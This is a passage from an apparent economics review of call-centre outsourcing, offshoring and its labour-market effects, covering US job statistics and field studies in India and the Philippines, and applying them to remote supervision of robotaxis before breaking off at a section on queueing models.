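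The premium still matters for robotaxi developers, because a company that pays its engineers well may also have to pay its remote assistants above the market rate. That gives it a reason to keep them off its payroll. If a subcontractor hires the assistants from the start, nobody's pay falls, so a before-and-after comparison will show no loss.

Saggio found in *The Consequences of Domestic Outsourcing* that outsourced workers in Italy had large and lasting losses of earnings, mostly because they lost their jobs. *Cutting hours through outsourcing* (2026) describes subcontractors competing for contracts by cutting hours and jobs at a site, which leaves the remaining staff with harder work and the client with poorer service. Subcontractors bidding to supervise robotaxis could do the equivalent by assigning more cars to each worker. Going from five cars per worker to six would cut the labour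 cost per car by 17%, as much as the pay gap between subcontractors and in-house centres.

### Monitoring, discretion and turnover

Holman and colleagues asked managers how far agents could choose their pace, methods, breaks and replies to customers, and how often supervisors listened to calls and gave feedback. Annual turnover varied with both:

| Agents' discretion | Monitored less than monthly | Monthly to weekly | Several times a week or daily |
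|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 29% | 36% |
| Moderate | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| High | 9% | 20% | 18% |

Where agents had little discretion, turnover was much higher under close monitoring. Where they had a lot, moving from occasional to regular monitoring affected turnover, but monitoring more often than that did not. The best jobs, which combined high discretion with little monitoring, were in 11% of centres but employed only 2% of agents. The worst, with little discretion and close monitoring, employed 36% of agents, because large centres controlled their staff more tightly.

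Monitoring does not necessarily cause all of this turnover. Managers whose staff keep leaving have many beginners, and may listen to more calls for that reason. Pay also complicates the comparison, since *Employer Strategies and Wages in New Service Activities* (Batt, Nohara and Kwon, 2010) found higher wages in centres that involved agents more in decisions about their work. The table also pools all the countries. India had the closest monitoring and 40% turnover, while turnover in Austria was 4%, so national differences account for some of the pattern.

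Those national differences were partly due to labour law and unions. Holman and colleagues divided the countries into eight "coordinated" economies with strong labour institutions, such as Germany and Sweden, four "liberal" ones, including Britain and the United States, and five recently industrialised ones, including India and Brazil. Supervisors typically monitored agents monthly in the first group, fortnightly in the second and at least weekly in the third. The share of agents in jobs with low discretion, close monitoring or both was 33% in the first group, 67% in the second and 82% in the third. Across all countries, turnover was 14% in centres with a union and 24% in those without.

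Strong institutions did not protect all workers. Employers in the coordinated economies filled a third of their jobs with part-time or temporary staff, partly because permanent staff were hard to dismiss. In the Netherlands, in-house agents earned 44% more than subcontractors' agents, even though subcontractors were covered by national bargaining. Batt and Nohara found that pay in Austria and Germany was about as unequal as in the United States, while pay inequality in Britain was closer to that of the coordinated group.

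If a German robotaxi company moved its assistants to Manila, a German works council could no longer bargain over how closely managers watched them.

### How complete the control was

In a 1998 paper about what they called "the new sweatshops", Sue Fernie and David Metcalf of the London School of Economics compared the call centre to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. They argued that agents who know a supervisor may be listening at any moment will discipline themselves.

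Phil Taylor and Peter Bain, who studied Scottish call centres, attributed the pressure on agents to the queue of calls. They wrote of an "assembly line in the head", meaning that an agent finishing one call knows another will follow at once. They also rejected the claim that supervisors had complete power. In a 2000 case study, they described agents who resisted the system and organised through a trade union.

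The international evidence supports Taylor and Bain on this point. Call centres everywhere bought much the same equipment, but *Institutions As Rules and Resources* cites a series of comparative studies that found surprisingly large differences between countries in how intrusively similar centres monitored their staff. The equipment made close control possible, but managers, unions and the law determined how far it went. The high turnover also suggests that many agents who could not resist left.

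Software has since removed one limit on control, the number of calls a supervisor has time to hear. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) examines the systems on sale to European employers, mainly those of the vendor Genesys. Such software can record every conversation, score the words an agent uses and classify the exchange as positive or negative. Some vendors claim to rate empathy from tone of voice, and some offer webcam monitoring of people working from home. Where such software is used, the survey's distinction between weekly and monthly monitoring matters much less.

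Christl worked mainly from technical documentation and could not establish how employers use these functions. One function is already a form of remote supervision, because it can require an agent to step in when a chatbot sends a request for help.

### Applying the surveys to people who supervise machines

If remote supervision followed the pattern in the survey, most centres would supervise machines in their own country, but subcontractors would employ more than half of the workers. An assistant who answers yes-or-no questions while software records the screen has little discretion and is constantly monitored. That combination was associated with 36% turnover.

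Training makes turnover on that scale expensive. A subcontractor that trains recruits for 14 days and loses a quarter of its staff each year pays for 3.5 days of training per job per year. If Motional's 60 days of training are working days, the same turnover would require 15 days per job, and 36% turnover would require almost 22. An employer could respond by improving the job to keep people, or by simplifying it so that recruits need less training. Call-centre subcontractors generally had simpler jobs and shorter training.

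Remote assistants who deal only with machines may avoid mistreatment by customers, one of the worst parts of call-centre work. *The high costs of outsourcing* links exhaustion among in-house agents at American telephone companies to this mistreatment, which grew worse when agents had to correct subcontractors' errors. Assistants who talk to stranded passengers would still face some of it, especially if they take over cases that a subcontractor has mishandled.

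A bigger difference is the time spent waiting. A subcontractor's agent took 80 calls a day with short gaps between them. Someone watching a single robot, or standing ready for a car that stops in traffic, may wait a long time and then have seconds to act. People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them the longer they watch. The survey's two measures of job quality, discretion and monitoring, don't capture this strain. A call-centre manager would see the waiting as waste and give the worker more machines, but a developer that needs an immediate answer has to pay for some waiting time.

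Mistakes are also more serious. A call-centre agent's error usually leads to a second call, whereas the wrong answer in Austin sent a car past a stopped school bus. Call centres check a sample of the work, which is a poor way to find rare but serious errors. Suppose an assistant answers 80 requests a day for 250 days a year, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, which makes two a year. A supervisor who reviewed ten of the assistant's answers a week, chosen at random, would find a dangerous one about once every 20 years. Software could review every answer and check what the car did next, but it might miss wrong answers that happened to do no harm.

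## Forecasts and statistics on jobs lost in the countries that sent work abroad

The surveys of the 2000s covered only call centres that were still open, so they left out people whose centres had closed. By 2004 offshoring was an election issue in the United States. Amiti and Wei (2009), in *Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses?*, counted 2,850 news reports that used the word "offshoring" between January and election day. Many repeated forecasts of how many jobs would be lost.

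### Forecasts for 2015

The most quoted number came from the technology research company Forrester, which predicted in 2002 that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015. In May 2004 it raised this to 3.4 million. It estimated that 315,000 had already gone by the end of 2003, less than 1% of jobs in the affected categories. Its analysts surveyed companies, visited India four times, and rated each job category by the nature of the work, how automated it was and whether people abroad had the skills. Some of their information came from firms that sold offshoring. Office jobs such as accounting and claims processing made up 1.6 million of the forecast total, according to Management-Issues' *US jobs exodus accelerating*.

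No agency counted the jobs that left, so nobody can say whether Forrester's forecast was right. The number of jobs that foreigners were doing for American companies by 2015 could have been in the low millions. The Philippine outsourcing industry alone employed more than a million people that year, though some of them served other countries. The damage Forrester forecast was less alarming than it sounded, because moving another 3.1 million jobs in 12 years means moving about 260,000 a year, in a workforce of over 140 million.

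The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in *The emerging global labor market* that 11% of the world's service jobs could in theory be done remotely, but it expected only 1.1% of the demand for service workers to go offshore by 2008. It attributed the gap mainly to barriers inside companies.

### How Blinder rated jobs

The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, produced the largest estimates in the debate. In 2006 he classified whole industries and guessed that 42 to 56 million American jobs, or 30 to 40% of the total, could eventually move abroad. For *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007), he and a research assistant went through 817 occupations, using a government database that describes the tasks in each one.

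Blinder's test was whether a service could reach its user over a long distance with little loss of quality. The skill involved did not matter. He first asked whether the worker had to be near a particular place in the United States, as a farmer or a nurse does. If not, he asked whether the worker had to be with a work unit, as a factory worker must be in the factory, and then whether the whole unit had to be in the United States. The answers produced four categories:

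| Category | Where the work must be | Example | Jobs in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, highly offshorable | Anywhere | Data entry | 8.2 million |
| II, offshorable | With a unit that can itself move | Most factory work | 20.7 million |
| III, non-offshorable | With a unit that must stay in the US | Shipping clerk | 8.8 million |
| IV, highly non-offshorable | At a particular place in the US | Child care | 92.6 million |

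Within the first three categories, Blinder ranked occupations from 100 down to 26. The numbers give only an order, so a rating of 80 does not mean an occupation is twice as likely to move as one rated 40. He rated telephone operators and telemarketers 95. Customer service representatives were too varied for a single rating, since some answer telephones and others visit clients. He split them into four equal parts, rated three 94, 70 and 38, and treated the fourth as immune.

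Blinder classed 22% of American jobs as offshorable when he counted only the first two categories, and 29% when he added the third. His best guess was 26 to 29%. More than half of these jobs were in Category II, which includes nearly all factory jobs, so service jobs made up only part of the famous "quarter of all jobs".

Blinder admitted that his ratings were matters of judgement. He hired a human resources professional to rate the occupations independently, and they agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73%. If each had made the same number of yes and no choices at random, they would have agreed on about 52%. A mechanical index built from the database had almost no relation to his ranking. Blinder took this as a sign that computers are poor at rating such things, but a sceptic could equally conclude that the ranking was arbitrary.

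He also stated repeatedly that he was estimating how many jobs could move, and that far fewer would. Press coverage often lost that distinction.

### What happened to the jobs on Blinder's list

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's ratings for 414 occupations to a large government household survey and tracked employment over the following decade. Occupations that Blinder had rated as easy to offshore grew no faster or slower than the rest. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a press account of the top group, 26 "highly offshorable" occupations. Of these, 15 had gained jobs and 11 had lost them, for a net loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. Employment fell for data-entry clerks and rose for actuaries.

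Ozimek did find a strong relationship between Blinder's ratings and working from home. The occupations Blinder rated most likely to move abroad had the largest increases in people working from home in the United States. Ozimek concluded that employers had used better communications to hire Americans remotely instead of foreigners.

The first finding is solid as a description, but the word "instead" is too strong. Nearly every job that can be done from Bangalore can also be done from a home in Ohio, so the two measures were bound to be related. The household survey covers only people living in the United States, so it could not have recorded hiring abroad. Only 5.2% of employed people worked at home in 2017, up from 3.3% in 2000. Most of the jobs on Blinder's list were probably still done in American offices.

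Ozimek worked for Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, and used its records to argue that Americans compete well. American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, though they may still have hired most of their freelancers abroad.

His result is evidence against using the ratings to predict which occupations would shrink. It doesn't refute Blinder's estimate, which was not a forecast of job losses. It is harder to tell whether offshoring had any effect, because an occupation can lose work to other countries and still grow. Finding out requires a measure of how much work went abroad.

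### Imported services and factory jobs

Amiti and Wei built such a measure for American manufacturers between 1992 and 2000. Manufacturers buy services such as accounting, computing and telecommunications, and some of these come from abroad. For each industry, the measure adds up five kinds of service:

service offshoring = sum of (industry's spending on the service ÷ its total inputs other than energy) × (national imports of the service ÷ national use of the service)

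Business services, for example, made up 12% of the average industry's inputs in 2000, and the country imported 2.2% of the business services it used. Multiplying the two puts imported business services at about 0.3% of inputs. Service offshoring as a whole rose from 0.18% of inputs in 1992 to 0.29% in 2000, while imported materials reached 17%.

In theory, cheap foreign services may reduce American employment by replacing workers or by letting a company produce the same output with fewer people. They may also increase employment by lowering the company's costs enough to raise sales. Amiti and Wei compared year-to-year changes in employment with changes in offshoring, allowing for wages, national trends and each industry's usual growth rate.

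They found no detectable effect of service offshoring on employment when they divided manufacturing into 96 industries, but a negative effect when they divided it into 450. The average industry lost 3% of its jobs over the period, but the industries that offshored most were small, so manufacturing as a whole lost only 0.4%, or a little under 70,000 jobs on their employment figures. Their explanation for finding no effect with 96 industries is that other industries in the same broad group grew enough to make up the loss. Industry totals cannot show whether the people who lost jobs were the ones who got the new jobs.

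The measure has a serious weakness, which Amiti and Wei acknowledge. No one recorded service imports by industry, so they assumed that every industry imported the same share of its services as the country as a whole. Business services made up 45% of greeting-card makers' inputs, so these companies appear to offshore about 1% of their inputs even if they bought all those services at home. The data also end in 2000, before most of the Indian boom, and leave out banks, airlines and telephone companies, which ran many of the call centres.

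### Workers who changed occupation

In *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, Liu and Trefler (2011) related changes in individual Americans' work between 1996 and 2007 to the growth of service imports from China and India. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, which interviews many of the same people a year apart. They distinguished workers who moved "up", to an occupation with higher average pay, from those who moved "down".

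Over ten years, they estimated, rising service imports had these effects:

- Downward moves increased by 17% and upward moves by 4%.
- The share of workers becoming unemployed rose by 0.9 percentage points, which they call large.
- People who stayed in their occupation earned 2.3% less, which they call tiny.

If people moved between occupations more or less at random, those who moved down lost 13.9% of their earnings and those who moved up gained 12.1%. But people choose work that suits them, and someone who leaves an office job for a shop may have been about to earn less in the office anyway. When Liu and Trefler allowed for this, the effect on movers' earnings was no longer statistically significant.

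Their earlier paper, *Much Ado About Nothing*, used almost the same data and reached a more optimistic conclusion. It found small losses from services that Americans bought from China and India, slightly larger gains from services that Americans sold there, and a positive net effect. The later paper added detail to these figures more than it contradicted them, by examining which direction people moved in.

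Averages can hide large losses for individual workers. If one worker in 100 loses a year's pay and the other 99 each get a rise of 1%, average pay hardly changes. In 2003 the subcontractor Sykes announced the loss of 1,800 seats, which was a disaster for some of the people in them. Even if every seat had been in the United States, the loss would have been about 0.001% of American jobs, too small for any national survey to detect.

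The household survey probably misses some of the worst cases. It returns to the same address, so anyone who moved away to find work drops out, and its one-year gap is too short to show whether a career recovered. It has the advantage of following individuals, unlike Amiti and Wei's industry totals.

### Which white-collar workers lost

Crinò's *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment* (2007) estimated how service offshoring affected demand for each of more than 100 American white-collar occupations. Offshoring raised employment in highly skilled occupations and lowered it in medium- and low-skilled ones. Among occupations at the same skill level, those whose work could be traded more easily did worse. The version published in 2010 covers 1997 to 2006.

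This helps to explain why Ozimek found no relationship. Blinder's most offshorable occupations included programmers, statisticians and actuaries as well as typists, so they were not especially low-skilled. If skilled occupations were growing and tradable ones were shrinking, a comparison that ignores skill could show no relationship even though offshoring had eliminated jobs. Crinò's comparison within skill levels is better suited to detecting such losses. However, the two studies cover different years, and this explanation is an inference that nobody has tested on Ozimek's data.

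A call-centre agent was on the losing side of both comparisons, with a tradable job that needed no degree.

The evidence on pay is weaker. Blinder found that the 5.7 million workers in the most offshorable occupations earned about 14% less in 2004 than others with similar education, even though few of their jobs had moved abroad. He suggested that the possibility of foreign competition alone might hold wages down. But *Alternative measures of offshorability*, his later household survey with the economist Alan Krueger, found no systematic effect of offshorability on wages or the chance of being laid off.

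### The number of American customer service representatives

The government's count of customer service representatives is the closest available measure of call-centre jobs in the United States. The early figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, and the later ones from WageDex's *Customer Service Representatives Salary*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures.

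| Year | Customer service representatives |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,854,750 |
| 2005 | 2,067,700 |
| 2016 | 2,707,040 |
| 2019 | 2,919,230 |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 |

Employment in the occupation grew by 57% between 2002 and 2019, while India and the Philippines were building their industries. It then stayed between 2.7 and 2.9 million until 2024. By May 2025 it was 11% below its peak and within 240 jobs of its 2015 level. The Bureau changed its definitions during this time, so small differences over long periods mean little.

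A separate household survey shows the recent fall happening between 2023 and 2024. The number of full-time customer service representatives dropped from 2,157,000 to 1,936,000 in that time, then hardly changed in 2025, according to *Employed full time*, a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The employer survey shows a slower, longer decline, possibly because it combines answers collected over three years. Both surveys show fewer of these workers than in 2023.

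Offshoring is probably not the main cause of that fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, updated in August 2026, predicts that employment will fall a further 5% by 2035 and attributes the decline to automation. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026) reports that, of the occupations the Bureau considers exposed to AI, this one had the largest job losses between May 2024 and May 2025.

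The earlier growth in American jobs shows that rising demand for customer service added more jobs than offshoring and automation together removed. It doesn't show that offshoring did no harm, as is sometimes claimed. Measuring the harm requires comparing the actual number of American agents with the number there would have been if the work had stayed. Suppose that 300,000 foreign agents were serving American callers in 2019, and that without them companies would have hired Americans for half of those jobs and left the other half of the calls to menus, websites or longer queues. There would then have been 150,000 more American jobs, about 5% of the total. A loss of that size could easily be missed in employment figures that were rising for other reasons.

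The occupation is also much broader than call centres. In May 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 269,120 customer service representatives in business support services, the industry that includes call-centre subcontractors. They made up 9% of the occupation. Another 188,580 worked for general merchandise retailers, many of them presumably at a counter. Insurers and banks also run telephone centres, so the number of people answering calls is well above 269,120, but the published totals don't include that number. The total for the occupation would have looked stable if call centres had cut staff while shops hired, or if a centre had closed in Idaho while another opened in Texas.

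Representatives' median hourly wage rose 71%, from $12.62 in 2002 to $21.53 in 2025, but it did not grow in real terms because consumer prices rose slightly more. Offshoring, automation and weaker unions may have contributed, but the wage data don't show how much each did.

### Short careers and reduced hiring

Few Americans make a career of call-centre work. The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth has followed about 9,000 people born between 1980 and 1984, recording their jobs in detail. About 8% had worked in a call centre at some time, but only 1.3 to 1.7% were doing so at any one time. The median stay was less than a year, and only about a quarter of those who left came back.

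With turnover this high, an employer can move work abroad without dismissing many people. Batt and colleagues found that centres in the United States lost an average of a third of their agents each year. At that rate, a centre with 1,000 agents can shrink to about 670 within a year by not replacing those who leave. The whole occupation can shrink in the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives, all of them to replace people who leave. The occupation shrank by roughly 130,000 in each of the two years to May 2025, less than half the number of expected annual openings.

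The people who lose out are then those the centre would have hired next. They include school leavers, since the job usually requires no degree and only two to four weeks of training. The same question now arises about AI and young support workers. None of the studies above measures these losses well, because someone a call centre never hired isn't counted as a laid-off agent, has no previous wage to compare, and may never learn that the job existed. Liu and Trefler's method tracks people already in an occupation, so it understates these losses.

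Call-centre closures can harm long-serving workers even though most stays are short. If 8% of people account for 1.5% of employment over roughly 20 years of adult life, they must have spent an average of three to four years each in call centres. Since the median stay is under one year, a minority must have stayed far longer. Victoria Kintzer of Bell of Pennsylvania was one of them. These workers had seniority and often union pay to lose, and had the most trouble matching either elsewhere.

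Among those who left, the most common next jobs were in other office work and sales, which together made up about half. Many of these jobs were no safer from offshoring. Blinder rated telemarketers 95 and a quarter of general office clerks 94, the same as the most exposed customer service representatives.

### Applying the results to remote supervision

Blinder's ratings are now a poor guide to remote supervision work. He gave driving a taxi as an example of work that cannot be delivered from a distance, and he rated stock clerks 34, in the non-offshorable group. Workers in the Philippines now advise robotaxis in American cities and step in when shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo fail. Blinder had ruled out technological breakthroughs, so this was a limit of the exercise rather than a mistake. His questions can still be used to classify the new jobs. A remote assistant does not need to be near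 the car or any work unit, which would put the job in Category I.

Remote supervision jobs that could move abroad may be more likely to do so than earlier service jobs were. McKinsey expected barriers inside companies to keep most service jobs at home, but a robotaxi developer setting up its first support centre has no existing agents to dismiss or leases to end. A licensing rule could still keep the work at home.

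Most of the jobs at risk in the home country are those of drivers and shop workers, whom none of these studies examined. In Goodall's example, one person in India supervises five American taxis. If those taxis previously had five drivers on duty, automation has removed five American jobs, and hiring the supervisor in the United States would reduce the loss to four. The proportion depends on how many supervisors a fleet needs, but where one person can supervise many machines, the location of the support centre matters much less to displaced drivers than the automation does.

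Whether driving jobs could decline with as little disruption as call-centre jobs depends on how long drivers stay in the job. An occupation that replaces a third of its workers each year can shrink quickly through reduced hiring. Where workers stay for decades, the downward job moves that Liu and Trefler found are a better guide than the smooth trend in the total number of customer service representatives. Crinò's results suggest that the engineers who build the machines would gain, though applying a study of office workers to drivers is a guess.

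If companies sent remote supervision abroad from the start, it would be even harder to detect in American job statistics than the offshoring of call centres was, because no American assistant would lose a job. The statistics have no separate category for remote assistants, so those in the United States would be counted under dispatchers, customer service representatives and other occupations. Those in Manila would not be counted at all. Ozimek could look back at 414 occupations because the government had counted them for years. A similar study of remote supervision will need staffing figures, by country, from the developers and their subcontractors.

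## Field studies in the countries that received the work

India's outsourcing industry grew so fast that people in many villages within a few hours of a call centre had never heard of it. This gave economists an unusual chance to compare places where people knew about the jobs with similar places where they did not.

### Recruiters in 80 Indian villages

Outsourcing firms around Delhi paid beginners 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month in 2003 ($110 to $220), about twice what other workers with similar education earned. Recruiters rarely went far outside the city because finding each recruit there cost too much. For *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* (2012), Jensen hired eight of these recruiters and sent them to places they would normally have skipped.

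He randomly chose 80 villages in districts 50 to 150 km from Delhi for visits from a recruiter, and another 80 as a control group. The recruiter held a session of four to six hours in each of three winters, naming firms that were hiring, testing people's English and running mock interviews. Women could also ask the recruiter for free help at any time. The recruiter did not help men. Few women over 25 had enough schooling to qualify. Interviewers visited 20 households per village in 2003, before the first session, and again in 2006. They also traced people who had left home.

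The recruiters reported placing women in jobs about 900 times. The table compares the two groups of villages in 2006. All rows except the last are for women aged 18 to 24.

| | Control villages | Difference in villages with a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Working in outsourcing | 0.4% | +4.6 points |
| Any paid work away from home | 21% | +2.4 points |
| Taking a training course, such as English or computing | 0.5% | +2.8 points |
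| Married | 71% | −5.1 points |
| Had given birth | 43% | −5.7 points |
| Number of children wanted | 3.0 | −0.35 |
| Girls aged 6 to 17 in school | 76% | +5.0 points |

Nearly half of the new outsourcing jobs seem to have gone to women who would have had other paid work anyway. The effect on marriage was about twice the net effect on employment, so some women probably put off marrying to train or to look for work. The estimate for marriage is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from under one percentage point to almost ten.

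Nothing changed for men, boys or older women, which supports the view that the jobs caused the changes. Jensen also checked whether the changes came from families being richer because a relative had found work. He looked only at households where nobody else had the ten years of schooling the jobs required, about 80% of the sample, and found much the same effects.

Jensen and Miller (2017), in *Keepin' 'em Down on the Farm*, studied the same kind of recruiting programme and grouped children by what their parents had wanted for them before it began. Enrolment rose among children whose parents hoped they would move away and fell among those whose parents wanted them at home. Some parents apparently feared that an educated child would leave for the city.

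The experiment measured the effect of telling people about jobs and helping them apply. It created no jobs, as Jensen points out, and the women he helped may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to others, most likely people in Delhi. The villages were also larger and closer to a big city than most in India.

### Service centres and nearby schools

In *Do IT service centers promote school enrollment?*, Oster and Steinberg (2013) found that each new centre raised the number of children in nearby primary schools by about 5%. They studied three southern states but left out Bangalore, Chennai and Hyderabad, where one more centre would have been unremarkable.

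The method compares each school with itself over time. If a school with 144 pupils, the average, grew by 7% in the year a centre opened nearby, while similar schools without a new centre grew by 2%, the estimated effect would be the difference of 5 percentage points. An earlier version, Oster and Millett (2010), *Do Call Centers Promote School Enrollment?* (Steinberg then published as Millett), gives the details. It covers about 239,000 schools, but the number of centres nearby changed for only 408 of them, so the result depends on those.

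The operators of these centres preferred towns with good infrastructure and qualified people, where enrolment might have risen anyway. Oster and Millett therefore tested whether schools were already growing in the years before a centre opened. They found no clear sign of this, although the estimates were too noisy to rule it out completely. Their evidence on cause is weaker than Jensen's, but it describes a change that happened without a researcher's intervention.

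The effect on enrolment faded within a few kilometres. In the 2010 version, a centre in the school's own postal district raised enrolment by 5.7%, and one about 2.3 miles away raised it by 3.6%. Centres about 4.6 miles away had no effect. Many Indians commute that far, so a family 4.6 miles away had almost the same chance of a job as a family next door. It probably lacked information about the jobs. Parents who walked past the centre, or knew somebody who worked there, learned that such jobs existed and what they required.

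The jobs required English. Enrolment in schools that taught at least partly in English rose by about 15% per centre, or 23 pupils at a typical school, and did not change in schools that taught only in local languages. This difference was largest for centres that handled telephone calls, while centres that did other work, such as data processing, increased enrolment in both kinds of school. Higher local incomes alone would not easily explain this pattern, and Oster and Millett estimated that a centre raised them by only 0.57%.

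The typical centre employed 80 people and drew about 180 more children into school, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Call centers inspire kids to stay in school* (2014), which summarises a later draft of the study. The centre could never have hired all of these children, but their schooling could still lead to jobs if the industry kept growing elsewhere. Neither this study nor Jensen's tracked whether they later found work.

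### Pay, cities and night shifts

Outsourcing workers in the Philippines also earned more than the local minimum wage. *Examining the Influence of Offshore Service Jobs on Personal Circumstances and Employability* (Marasigan and Beerepoot, 2015) reports a 2014 survey of 358 of these workers in Metro Manila. Entry-level staff had a median basic wage of 18,250 pesos a month ($400), 80% above the legal minimum. But 84% of the sample had degrees, and graduates can often earn more than the minimum wage in other jobs. Jensen's comparison with similarly educated workers is fairer, although the people who got the jobs may still have had better English or more confidence.

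The jobs were mostly in big cities. Jensen reported that 95% of Indian outsourcing jobs were around seven cities. Nearly 80% of the Philippine jobs were in Metro Manila. The development magazine Rural 21 describes some exceptions, small Indian firms that run centres in the countryside and pay about double what local shops do. In *Globalization, Internal Migration, and Public Goods Provision in Emerging Economies*, Helms and Lim (2025) found that the people who moved to places with globalised jobs in India were mainly from advantaged groups. They argue that public services suffer in the areas these people leave. Jensen's experiment could not have detected this, because only a few women a year left, or commuted from, villages of about 1,900 people.

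Night work, caused by the time difference, was another drawback. In winter, nine in the morning in New York is ten at night in Manila, about when the graveyard shift begins. In the Manila survey, 49% of workers were on that shift. Parents worried about their children's health and journeys to work. One mother told her daughter that she was "only investing for your future hospitalization bills" and found her a government job instead. This is good evidence of what families disliked, but not of how much harm the shifts did, because Marasigan and Beerepoot did not compare the health of night and day workers. The 80% pay advantage excludes the extra pay for night work, so night workers earned more than that figure suggests.

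Remote supervision would not always mean working at night. Manila is an hour behind Tokyo, so workers there could supervise machines in Tokyo during the day. If a robotaxi fleet in San Francisco is busiest between 6 p.m. and midnight, its assistants in Manila would be busiest between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. A fleet that runs around the clock still needs somebody awake at every hour, but the night shifts could need the fewest people.

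### Whether the jobs led anywhere

Critics called these centres "electronic sweatshops" where graduates did work that needed little of what they had studied. *Employability of offshore service sector workers in the Philippines* (Beerepoot and Hendriks, 2013) supports part of this with a survey of 200 workers in Baguio, a university city of about 300,000 people north of Manila. About 73% had a college degree, and the call-centre agents included people who had studied biology or political science. Almost 90% did not find the job very difficult, and some agents said they often worked on "automatic pilot".

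Beerepoot and Hendriks reply that critics should judge the jobs by what else was available and by what workers could do next. Before an American call-centre company arrived in 2004, Baguio offered graduates few opportunities, and many left. Of the workers surveyed, 46% said they would leave the city if the outsourcing jobs disappeared. Workers said they were improving their English, computer skills and ability to deal with people, and 40% expected to be working abroad within five years.

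The experience of a young nurse in the Manila study lends some support to both sides. She took her application to a hospital, saw the queue of other applicants, and walked to a nearby call centre, which hired her the same day. Her training went unused, but it might have gone unused without the call centre too, because there was a shortage of nursing jobs.

The reply has weaker evidence about workers' later careers, because it relies on what they hoped would happen. Most of the Baguio workers in simpler jobs expected the experience to help them find work abroad, but nobody checked how many succeeded. Marasigan and Beerepoot interviewed 32 people who had left outsourcing for other sectors, and only one had found the new job through a former outsourcing colleague. The friends people made at work mostly knew about other outsourcing jobs. Many workers moved between firms without leaving the industry,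 and some stayed because they saw no alternative.

Promotion could be fast. Baguio workers in middle-ranking posts had waited an average of nine months for their first promotion in simpler work and a year in skilled work. These averages leave out everybody who was still waiting, and in the Manila survey 78% were in entry-level jobs. Beerepoot and Hendriks also expected promotion to slow down as the industry matured. Slower growth would probably have this effect because it creates fewer leadership posts. Philippine outsourcing employment grew by about a third a year between 2004 and 2010, from 100,500 to 524,000. At that rate, a centre with 1,200 agents in teams of 12 that lost 20 of its 100 team leaders in a year would have 53 leadership posts to fill, compared with 20 if it stopped growing.

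### What the gains depended on

The gains in these studies depended on an industry that hired beginners in large numbers. Indian outsourcing grew by 30 to 40% a year between 2000 and 2008. More than 100,000 people aged 20 to 23 worked in Indian call centres, according to an early industry estimate quoted by Knowledge at Wharton. Firms required 10 or 12 years of schooling and some English but no experience, so a parent in a village could reasonably think that a daughter who stayed in school would have a chance of being hired.

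Remote supervision might employ only hundreds of people in a host country. If it had 500 jobs and lost a quarter of its staff each year, the rate at subcontractors in the international survey, it would hire 125 people a year. Jensen's recruiters made about 300 placements a year from 80 villages. An industry of that size could not have provided enough jobs for his experiment, let alone changed what parents across a country expect for their daughters.

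Remote supervision jobs might not go to beginners either. A subcontractor with thousands of call-centre agents can move some of them to the new work, particularly now that automation is starting to take over tasks in India and the Philippines, as CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes. Those agents would keep a job they might otherwise have lost, but school leavers would gain nothing. Waymo's requirement that assistants hold a driving licence would also exclude some of the young women whom Jensen's recruiters helped.

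A small supervision centre could still affect nearby schools, since the Indian centres were small too. The effect on English-language schools might be weaker, because remote assistants talk less than call-centre agents. But if a centre of 80 people drew 180 children into school and there were no others like it, families would have been misled about how many such jobs existed. The Indian families, by contrast, were responding to an industry with more than two million jobs by 2010.

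Higher pay per worker could not make up for the small number of supervision jobs. In the Manila survey, entry-level pay exceeded the minimum wage by about $170 a month, or roughly $2,000 a year. That comes to $1 billion a year for 500,000 workers and $1 million for 500. To match the larger total, each of the 500 would have to earn about $2 million a year above the minimum wage.

The jobs would also probably stay in the capital. Baguio got its call centres partly because employers in Metro Manila were running short of recruits. A few hundred remote assistants would fit in one Manila office building, and their employer would have little reason to recruit elsewhere.

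## Queueing models: why centres pool work and how many supervisors a fleet needs

Remote supervision could employ a few hundred people or many thousands. The number depends on how often machines need help, how long each request takes and how long a machine can wait for an answer. Telephone companies learned to calculate staff numbers from such figures a century ago, and call centres still use their methods.

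### Offered load and the Erlang C formula

A centre's offered load is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. If 600 calls arrive in an hour and each lasts a minute, the load is 10, so ten agents are busy on average. Ten agents would not be enough, because calls arrive irregularly. At one moment 14 people might want to talk and at another only six, and agents cannot save idle time for later.

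The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published a formula in 1917 that gives the chance that a caller has to wait. For m agents and a load of a, it is:

chance of waiting = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)! + X), where X = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

The terms before X are the relative chances that no agent is busy, that one is, that two are, and so on. X covers every case in which all the agents are busy. With two agents and a load of 1, X is 1 and the terms before it are 1 and 1, so one caller in three has to wait.

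The formula, known as Erlang C, assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any agent can take any call, and that nobody hangs up. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, warn that its predictions can be highly inaccurate when its assumptions fail. Callers do hang up, and robotaxis can also stop needing help while they wait. According to Waymo (2024), a car waiting for advice keeps looking for its own solution and usually finds one.

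### The square-root rule

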